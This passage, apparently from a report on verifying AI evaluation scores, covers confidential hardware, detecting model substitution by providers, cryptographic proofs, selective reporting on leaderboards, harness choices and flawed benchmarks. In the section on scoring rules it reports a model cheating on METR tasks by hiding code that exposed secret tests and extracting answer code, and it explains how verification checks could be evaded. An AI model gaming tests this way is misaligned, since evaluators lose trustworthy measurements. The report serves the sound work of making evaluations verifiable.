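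A verifier can make this harder by accepting reports only from chips it has already registered and ideally sealed. AMD's standard signing key is unique to each chip, and the report includes the chip's identifier. Some cloud companies prefer an alternative key that hides which chip signed the report. Asad and colleagues rate the two keys as equivalent for showing that genuine AMD hardware signed the report, but a verifier worried about one compromised machine has good reason to insist on the standard key.

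Moving the machine to the evaluator's site stops the developer from tampering with it, but gives the evaluator physical access to hardware containing the developer's weights, which few developers would accept. At a neutral site, both sides depend on a third party, much as they did in the arrangement that enclaves were supposed to replace, although the third party would now have to mount a physical attack to cheat, whereas before it could just read a file.

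Large models are also harder to evaluate at a neutral site. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one GPU, but Trask and colleagues expect evaluations of the largest models to need clusters of confidential machines, which they name as the next step. A neutral host would need its own costly cluster, so evaluations of the most capable models are more likely to run on the premises of the developer or its cloud provider.

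## Checking that the model served is the model tested

Even if a score is authentic, customers may not get the model that was tested, because the company running the service (the provider) can change the model or its settings afterwards. The provider may be the developer or another firm that hosts the developer's model. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) lists ways for a provider to save money: sending requests to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights with fewer bits, skipping layers, cutting off long inputs, allowing less hidden reasoning, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. Song argues that customers can't detect these methods from the response text alone if the provider uses them rarely enough.

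Providers also get the settings wrong by accident. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that some companies hosting the open model Kimi K2 reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference implementation (a trusted copy of the model and its software) on rough statistics of the model's tool use. They also describe a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and the bug went unnoticed for weeks.

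Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, give an exact definition of what the customer is owed. Let M* be the model that the customer contracted for, which here means the model that took the test. Let S be whatever actually answers the requests, and let D measure the distance between two distributions of complete answers. The service has integrity if the bill matches the published prices and

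D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε for every input x in the customer's workload

The definition needs the tolerance ε because a service can rarely reproduce its own answers exactly.

### Why an exact repeat fails

The obvious check is to send a prompt to the service, run the same prompt on a trusted copy, and compare the answers. Language-model software normally picks each token at random, according to probabilities that the model calculates. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token (this is called a "greedy" run), so in theory two copies of the same model give identical answers.

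The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which the open model Qwen3-235B was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All of them began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences followed. The most common answer appeared only 78 times, so a verifier that reran this prompt and required an exact match would reject an honest provider at least 92% of the time.

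The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. Thinking Machines found that the calculations inside a language model give the same result every time for the same batch, so the differences come from changes in the batch and not, as is often said, from the chip's parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order. Other users' requests can therefore alter the last digits of a calculation and, occasionally, a word in the answer.

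Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of this software took 42 seconds to serve 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software. If a provider accepted the slowdown, a verifier could again compare outputs exactly, but only with the same type of chip and the same software. Karvonen and colleagues expect that verifiers will still need statistical methods, because real services use several kinds of GPU and their own custom code.

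### Comparing samples of answers

A verifier that can only buy answers from the service can still compare many of them with answers from a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of observations could have come from the same distribution. They measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic is then

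average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 6 positions on average, while answers from different sources agree at 5. The statistic is then 6 + 6 − (2 × 5) = 2, whereas two identical models would give a value near zero. To check whether chance could produce a 2, the verifier can shuffle all the answers into two new groups, recalculate the statistic, and repeat this many times. If the shuffled groups almost never reach 2, the models probably differ.

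Gao and colleagues tried this on five open models with 25 short Wikipedia extracts as prompts, about ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer. The altered versions had quantised weights or a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the median probability of detecting a real alteration (the power) was 77.4%, so the false-accept rate e from the earlier arithmetic was 22.6%. A pass multiplies the odds that the model is unaltered by 0.95/0.226, or about 4.2, which raises a 50% probability to 81%.

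The test is best at detecting large changes. Even when comparing text character by character, which is harder than comparing tokens, it detected every swap of one model for another except between some members of the Llama family, where its power fell to about 75%. It also detected further training on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when those examples were code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. It had much less power to distinguish 16-bit weights from the 32-bit original. Collecting more answers increases the test's power against most alterations, but some may go undetected at any sample size because two different distributions can produce the same average number of matching positions.

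In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each a version of Llama offered by one of nine providers. They found that 11 differed from the weights that Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. The most expensive single audit cost 93 cents. Together.ai passed every test although it had disclosed that it quantised models. The disclosure may not have covered these endpoints, but a pass clearly can't rule quantisation out. (Liang is a co-founder of Together.ai, which the paper discloses along with a statement that the company did not see the results before publication.)

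The published score may still be right for a service that fails the test. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. Some pairs were far apart in wording but similar in accuracy, often because both solved hardly any problems and failed in different ways. A verifier that finds a difference therefore still needs to re-run the evaluation on the service.

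### Replaying the random choices

Sampling tests leave a provider a lot of freedom, because many different answers are plausible under the same distribution. Karvonen and colleagues remove most of that freedom by fixing the randomness. The software generates its random numbers from a seed, a starting value that determines all of them. A verifier with the seed and a reference implementation can work out which token the service should have chosen at each step.

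Their method, Token-DiFR, uses a common way of picking tokens. The model gives every possible next token a number called a logit. The software adds a random number to each logit and takes the token with the largest sum. With the right kind of noise (from the Gumbel distribution), this picks each token with exactly the probability that the model assigned to it. The verifier feeds the prompt and the returned answer through its own copy, adds the same noise and calculates a score for each token:

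score = (logit + T × noise, for the verifier's preferred token) − (logit + T × noise, for the returned token)

T is the temperature. Here is an invented example with three possible tokens and T = 1.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Noise from the seed | Sum | Score if returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 5.0 | 67% | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| coffee | 4.2 | 30% | 1.4 | 5.6 | 0 |
| milk | 2.0 | 3% | 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

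The verifier expects "coffee", although "tea" is more probable before the noise is added. Rounding differences of 0.01 in each logit could not reverse a lead of 0.3, so an honest provider also returns "coffee". Rounding can change the choice only when two sums nearly tie, and then the score is tiny. A verifier without the seed would have no reason to object to "tea", since it is the most probable of the three before the noise. "Milk" scores 2.7, and many such scores would be hard to explain by rounding. The method averages scores over many tokens and caps very large ones so that a few odd tokens don't dominate the average.

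Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between an honest provider and the verifier. They tested three open models, with about a million tokens for each configuration. They measured performance by AUC, which describes how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. An 8-bit cache, which stores reusable intermediate results at lower precision, typically took 1,000–5,000 tokens to detect. Detection takes this many tokens because a slightly altered model often still produces over 95% of the expected tokens, and matching tokens add nothing to the score.

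These AUCs apply to the alterations the researchers made, so a verifier cannot treat them as a false-accept rate against a provider that is trying to pass. The researchers did test one evasion, in which the provider serves 4-bit weights and adjusts the temperature until the returned tokens' average probability under the reference model looks right. Detection fell almost to chance for an older check that measures this probability without using the seed, but Token-DiFR continued to work.

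The verifier can check a finished answer in one pass because its copy of the model can process all the tokens in parallel. Checking typically has three to five times the throughput of generating the answer. If a fault affects the service consistently, the verifier only has to check a random sample of the traffic. The verifier should also choose the seed, because a provider that chose it could generate ten answers with ten seeds and return the best one, which would still get a perfect score.

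Many services don't let customers set a seed. A verifier can avoid this problem by testing at temperature zero, where there is no noise to reproduce, and checking whether the service returned the most likely token. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could serve the correct model only at temperature zero. The test would therefore catch an honest mistake, but it provides little evidence about ordinary traffic from a provider with a reason to cheat.

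### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Tokens reveal little about the calculation that produced them, because quite different logits can lead to the same token. A cooperating provider can also send a compressed record of the model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes each token. The verifier then runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the records. Ordinary hashes would be useless for this, because rounding alone would change them. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a locality-sensitive hash, which stays similar when the input changes slightly. It records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's final hidden layer and packs them into a polynomial to save space.

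Karvonen and colleagues' alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the whole list of activations by a random matrix that both sides generate from a shared seed. This might shrink a list of 4,096 numbers to 8, which at two bytes per number reduces it from 8,192 bytes to 16. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so if the short lists are far apart, the full lists probably are too. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two output tokens, and needed 25–75% less data than earlier methods for the same accuracy. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small alterations such as quantisation. But a separate classifier they trained on the same TOPLOC records detected 4-bit weights from a few tokens, so the records contain enough information and the weakness is in the threshold.

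Matching fingerprints don't show that the model wrote the text, however precise they are. A developer could have experts write the answers to a test, then feed the questions and answers through the genuine model and record the activations. The verifier would do the same with its own copy, and the records would match. Karvonen and colleagues therefore describe a matching fingerprint as proof only that the text and activations could be reconstructed together. Token-DiFR would expose this trick, because the experts' words would rarely match those the model would generate from the seed.

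The risk of a faked fingerprint depends on the provider's motive. Karvonen and colleagues argue that faking one requires running the correct model anyway, which removes the saving that made a cheaper model attractive. That may be slightly too strong, because by their own figures processing a finished text is three to five times as efficient as writing it. A provider could write with a small model, process the result with the large one, and still save money. A developer trying to improve a score isn't trying to save money, and the cost of one extra pass over a few hundred answers would be trivial.

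*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC with other checks while training a model on computers belonging to many strangers, who earned rewards for generating text. Validators checked the activations up to 100 times faster than the contributors could produce the text, and ran separate checks on the sampling and the data. Contributors didn't know which outputs would be checked and faced penalties for invalid ones. A developer under audit has different incentives, because a good score may be worth far more to it than any such penalty.

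### What counts as noise

To use any of these scores, the verifier must decide how large a difference to accept. It normally collects scores from runs it considers honest and sets a threshold near the top of their range, so its choice of runs determines which alterations pass. The next table uses invented average scores and three possible thresholds.

| What the provider runs | Average score | Threshold 0.003, from the same GPU type only | Threshold 0.007, from several GPU types | Threshold 0.010, from runs with an 8-bit cache |
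|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model, same GPU type | 0.002 | passes | passes | passes |
| Correct model, another GPU type | 0.006 | flagged | passes | passes |
| 8-bit cache | 0.009 | flagged | flagged | passes |
| 4-bit weights | 0.050 | flagged | flagged | flagged |

The strictest threshold leads to a false accusation, and the loosest misses a real alteration, the 8-bit cache. Testing more tokens doesn't help, because the cache scores 0.009, below the loosest threshold, and more tokens only make that score more certain.

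Karvonen and colleagues faced this choice with one of their models, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Running it on a different but legitimate software package, from Hugging Face, produced differences about as large as those from an 8-bit cache. They judged these differences too large to treat as noise and left the package out of their main calibration data. Even so, pooling several GPU set-ups made it hard for the standard score to detect the smallest changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect them. For everyday use, they suggest a simpler method, which is to make a small deliberate change to one reference set-up, such as using an 8-bit cache, and accept anything no worse than the result. A provider that uses an 8-bit cache will then pass by design.

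Similarly, when Gao and colleagues audited commercial endpoints, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Llama, since both are in common use. They acknowledge that this may reduce the test's power.

Calibration therefore sets a practical value for ε in Zhou and colleagues' definition. A developer that supplies the "honest" runs can widen the accepted range by including a sloppy implementation. It is safer for the verifier to generate the runs itself, agree in writing with the developer on which precisions and software are acceptable, and repeat the original evaluation at the edge of the accepted range. If the score on dangerous tasks is the same with an 8-bit cache, allowing that cache does little harm. If the score changes, the threshold is too loose for that evaluation, even if customers would never notice the difference.

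### Cryptographic proofs

The checks described so far require a trusted copy of the model, or at least answers from one. A cryptographic proof can remove this requirement. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights. Like a hash, the commitment fixes the weights, but it also lets the provider prove facts about calculations that use them. With each answer, the provider supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from that prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing else about the weights. The guarantee comes from mathematics, so the verifier doesn't have to rely on a chip maker's key, as it does with signed receipts from an enclave.

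The main obstacle has been the time the proofs take. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by MobileNet, a small image-recognition network. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed 986 seconds to generate commitments for Llama-2-13B and 803 seconds to prove one pass through the model. They repeat an estimate by Ong and colleagues that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days for the commitments and another 18 for the proofs. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes new commitments and a new pass for every token. A provider may be able to commit to the weights once and reuse the commitment, and a single pass can cover all the tokens of a finished answer if the proof system can handle the length.

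A proof of a whole evaluation would have to cover every answer and the scoring. An early example, cited by Gao and colleagues, is zkCNN (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021), which covers both the predictions and the accuracy of convolutional networks, a type widely used for images. For a language model, proving the answers to 500 questions at 803 seconds each would take more than four and a half days, even if each question needed only one pass. A developer might accept that delay for a single headline score but would be unlikely to accept it for every customer request.

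#### Proving a random part of the calculation

In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) reduce the computation needed by proving only part of each run. In September 2026 they reported a test on Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, which they divided into 163 chunks. The provider commits to all the numbers that pass between chunks before it learns which chunks it must prove. It always proves the first and last chunks, which tie the calculation to the prompt and the answer, plus three chosen at random from the other 161. Producing the proof took 1,259 seconds, about 21 minutes, on a machine with two terabytes of memory. Checking it took 46.3 seconds and did not require the weights.

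If one of the 161 chunks is false, a sample of three has a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of including it. The false-accept rate is about 98%, so a pass multiplies the odds that the calculation was correct by only 1.02. Sampling 20 chunks raises the chance of detection to 12.4%. The method works much better against a provider that falsifies more chunks. If eight are false, a sample of 20 has a 66% chance of including at least one. A provider would have to falsify many chunks to save a lot of money, but might need to falsify only one or two to change an answer. Lim and Yong use a single false chunk as the worst case, but they don't claim that a provider could get any answer it wanted that way.

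An outside party also has to record one set of commitments for each request before supplying the randomness. If the software instead derives the random choice from the commitments alone, the provider can fabricate a chunk, see which chunks the software chooses, and try again until they don't include the false one. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, so a forgery that would survive one random choice in a thousand would take about 12.5 seconds on average.

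Lim and Yong's proof also applies to a fixed-point version of the model, because their proof system can't work directly with the floating-point numbers that services normally use. The two versions agreed on the most likely next token at about 85% of 334,705 positions in a standard text. If disagreements were independent, a 20-token answer would be identical in both versions only about 4% of the time. An honest provider that serves the floating-point version would therefore often be unable to prove its own answers, and would have to serve the fixed-point version instead. Lim and Yong say that a proof about the fixed-point version is not evidence that an earlier floating-point run took place. Their prototype also isn't zero-knowledge, so the proofs may reveal something about the weights.

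#### Proving the calculation that services normally run

Song's FlashProve-Next (November 2026) is an attempt to handle ordinary floating-point calculation. Extra software records intermediate values while the service runs as usual. Afterwards, the provider commits to this record and proves a random sample of its steps. A published limit for each type of operation sets how much rounding error the proof may accept. Song found no false rejections in about 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations on five models, so honest providers should be able to produce their proofs.

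A valid proof shows that the provider holds a record of a calculation that fits the committed weights, settings and hidden prompts, and that leads to the visible answer, within stated limits. It does not show which machine did the work or when, so a provider could answer first and calculate the record later. Song argues that this is harmless because it takes at least as much computation as honest work. That is a good answer to a customer worried about getting a cheaper model than the one they paid for.

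The stated limits are a bigger problem for evaluations. By default, the guarantee applies only if at least half of the calculation (weighted by the computation required) or half of the generated tokens break the rules. Cheating on that scale is almost certain to fail. The probability that 105 random checks would all miss it is (1/2)^105, and even with 2^64 attempts the provider would have only about a 2^−41 chance of success. Below the limit there is no guarantee, so a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose the limit with money-saving shortcuts in mind, such as replacing the whole model, which affects nearly everything. But a multiple-choice score depends on one letter per question, and a safety score may depend on whether the answer starts with a refusal. Lowering the limit to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the proof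 then takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

The allowance for rounding also lets a provider skip some of the computation. When a model processes a long text, many earlier tokens have almost no influence on the next one, and ignoring them changes the result by no more than rounding would. In Song's measurements on a four-billion-weight model, a provider that knew exactly which tokens to ignore could skip 34–55% of the computation on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. An additional check reduced this to 19–37%.

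One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds on a GPU, using a lighter setting of 153 samples that relies on randomness from outside. Tests on larger models covered a reduced setting or only part of the proof. The mathematical argument that the fastest version hides the weights is also unfinished. All of this evidence comes from a preprint by one independent researcher, Song, who also made the deliberate attempts at cheating. Llama-2-70B is more than 100 times the size of the model in the 450-second test, so neither system has yet been shown to prove a large model's ordinary calculations with a practical amount of computing.

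### When nobody outside has the weights

For an open model, anyone with enough hardware can run a reference copy. For a closed model, Token-DiFR and the fingerprint methods work only if someone the verifier trusts holds the weights. That could be an evaluator, a regulator, or software inside an enclave. The developer can also run the checks itself, as Karvonen and colleagues recommend. This is a sensible way to catch bugs like the one at Anthropic, but an outsider who doubts the developer would still have to trust its report of the results.

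Model equality testing is the exception, because it requires only two sets of answers. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service's current answers with its earlier ones. An evaluator could collect answers through the public service in the week of the test and again every month. A difference would show that something had changed, though perhaps for the better. The evaluator could then ask the developer for an explanation or run the evaluation again. However, if the public service already differed from the tested model in the first week, the later comparisons would not reveal it.

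To reduce that risk, the evaluator can also compare answers from the endpoint it tested with answers from the public service. Both endpoints must use the same temperature, hidden instructions and safeguards, or the test will pick up those differences rather than a change of model. The developer still controls both endpoints and could recognise the evaluator's account or prompts, so the evaluator should buy access under ordinary customer accounts and use prompts that resemble normal traffic.

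Customers have few other options if the provider won't help. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences for model services and found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider on their own. Customers have another option when the provider is a reseller that claims to pass requests on to a well-known developer. The developer has the genuine weights and usually has no reason to hide a substitution by the reseller, so it could supply reference answers for the comparison.

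Practical proofs would let a developer keep the weights private, but someone would still have to link the proofs to the test. Lim and Yong point out that a commitment identifies particular weights, not the name a company markets them under. A customer who receives a valid proof can rely on the published score only if the evaluator recorded the same commitment when testing the model.

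## What an authentic score leaves open

Suppose the earlier checks all succeed, so a real run did produce the 12% on computer-intrusion tasks, and customers get the model that was tested. The claims of completeness and meaning are still unverified, because the developer may have picked this result from several, and another harness, scoring rule or set of questions might have given a very different number.

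### Choosing the best of many runs

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

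The votes were real, but the best of several scores tends to be too high even when all the variants are equally good. Take a model with an even chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly. Its true score is 50%, and the standard error of one run is 2.2 points. If the developer makes k runs and publishes the highest, the expected score is about

50% + m(k) × 2.2 points

where m(k) is the average of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. The table also shows what happens to a check that a false claim would pass 5% of the time. If the developer can try k times and show only a success, the false-accept rate rises to 1 − (1 − 0.05)^k.

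| Runs, k | m(k) | Expected best score | False-accept rate | Odds multiplied by at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 5.0% | 20 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 51.3% | 9.8% | 10.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 53.4% | 40.1% | 2.5 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 54.5% | 75.0% | 1.3 |

With 27 hidden attempts, a pass provides almost no evidence. A developer that wants a low score on a dangerous test can publish its worst run instead, which lowers the expected score to 45.5%.

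Singh and colleagues tried this on the live leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's operators objected that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. They are right, but a developer that publishes its best score is exploiting exactly this noise. If the intervals of about ±21 points are the usual 95% ones, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score 22 points too high. Variants that really differ offer a wider choice. (Singh and colleagues also simulated this case, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from 10 in another.)

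LMArena also replied that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. That may make the contest fairer, but the published scores would still be too high. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every submitted score permanently and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time. Arena, as the site is now called, updated its rules in April 2026, and they require developers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is the one they will release. This helps show that the two models are the same, although it relies on the developer's word, and it doesn't address the selection of the best-scoring variant.

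A more general remedy is to register runs in advance. Before the test, the developer or evaluator records the model's hash, the harness, the number of attempts and how it will interpret the result. Afterwards, it reports every registered run. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends fixing the sampling strategy and the decision criteria before the release decision.

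Registration helps even if the developer practises in secret. Suppose the developer tries 27 equally good variants and registers the one that scores highest. The registered run is a new draw, so its expected score is 50% again, not 54.5%. It should use new questions, because the chosen variant may happen to suit the old ones. As with launches in an enclave, the verifier also has to count a missing result against the developer.

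### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a model must work out without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with human players. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports running Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model doesn't lose the beginning. The table shows four of the six reasoning settings, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

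| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports an earlier experiment that helps to explain why. A previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored low in the official harness, which deleted its private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning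 and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, using about a sixth of the output tokens.

OpenAI recommends these settings because its own products use them. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats all developers' models alike. Both positions are reasonable, since the Standard score compares models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter score shows what Astra can do with the features designed for it. But comparing one kind of score with the other is misleading. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's score on that harness was 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

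A developer can include the harness's hash in the signed statement, so that nobody can later attach the score to a different set-up. The verifier must then decide whether the harness suits the claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three cases:

- To show what a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest credible harness, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have.
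- To compare models, the evaluator should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance.
- To show that safeguards work, the evaluator should use the strongest credible attack, including any special harness an attacker might build.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. But it can't read the reasoning the Provider Adapter preserves, so outsiders can't fully check what the model carried from one move to the next.

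### Three results from the same attempts

Even with a fixed harness, someone has to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same basic harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

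| How METR treats detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The longest estimate is at least 24 times the shortest, although all three come from the same recorded attempts. Each rule for counting cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut. Counting it as success rewards the model for breaking the test. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Undetected cheating counts as success under every rule, so even the shortest estimate, 11.3 hours, could be too high.

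METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. The outside assessment therefore depended partly on the developer's own numbers.

OpenAI's playbook describes a milder case. METR's initial estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, which fell to about 6 when human reviewers excluded successes obtained by reward hacking. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those decisions. To check the decisions, a verifier needs transcripts of the attempts so that it can apply the disqualification rule itself. Ideally, the evaluator will have registered that rule before seeing the results.

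Scoring programs also contain ordinary bugs. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found that a widely used program for scoring mathematics answers scored the benchmark's own reference solutions at only about 70%. After they fixed it with the program's developers, the reference solutions scored 100%. Before any important run, an evaluator should test the scorer on a set of answers known to be right, to check that it is not too strict, and a set known to be wrong, to check that it is not too lenient.

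### When the questions are at fault

A score is also misleading if the model has seen the questions before, a problem called contamination. To measure its effect, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small models, with 34 million to 344 million weights, on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as those that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum.

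The researchers then reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording. Scores fell to 0.04% or less, so the models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics they could use elsewhere. The uncontaminated models also scored almost nothing, so the experiment shows how far memory alone can raise a score, but not how much it would add to the score of a model that is already good at mathematics. The figure of 100 copies may not apply to commercial models, because larger models gained more from the same number of copies and additional training on fresh text weakened the effect.

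A verifier can rewrite a sample of the questions with new numbers and compare the scores. It can also raise the model's sampling temperature. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with few copies of the test in their training data, but cut the scores of the most contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong token can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution.

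#### Two programming benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source projects. In each problem, the model has to fix a bug, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, such as tests that required a function name not given in the problem description, or that checked for features nobody had asked for.

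The audit also found contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each model reproduced the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID.

The two defects affect scores in opposite directions. If the 82 or so faulty problems cannot be solved honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A model that remembers the original repairs can do better, because it knows the missing function name. When OpenAI published the audit, the best reported score was 80.9%, close to that limit. Further gains could therefore have come from memory or lucky guesses as easily as from skill.

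OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter selected 286 suspicious tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Tasks that the filter missed did not get this review, so the true number may be higher. The best models had passed 80.3% of all tasks. If 30% were broken, at least 10 percentage points of that score must have come from broken tasks, some of which accepted incomplete repairs. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions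 from the projects' histories.

#### Secret questions can be wrong too

Keeping questions private, whether by contract or in an enclave, reduces contamination but lets fewer people spot mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI keeps almost entirely private. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version released in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Earlier scores were authentic results on a faulty test, so a report has to give the benchmark's version as well as its name.

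FrontierMath was not completely private either. OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. That doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but an outsider comparing OpenAI's score with a rival's would want separate results for the problems OpenAI has and the ones it doesn't.

### Who runs the test

Who runs the test affects which of these problems a verifier can find. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced models, separates confirmation from robustness assessment. In confirmation, an outsider checks the developer's own evaluation, which can include repeating the developer's test (replication). In robustness assessment, the outsider applies its own methods.

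| Who runs it | What it adds | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Detailed knowledge of the model and its best settings | The developer chooses the harness, the scoring and which runs to publish |
| An evaluator, through the developer's interface | The evaluator chooses the questions, scores the answers and knows how many runs it made | The developer controls which model answers, and the evaluator may miss settings that matter |
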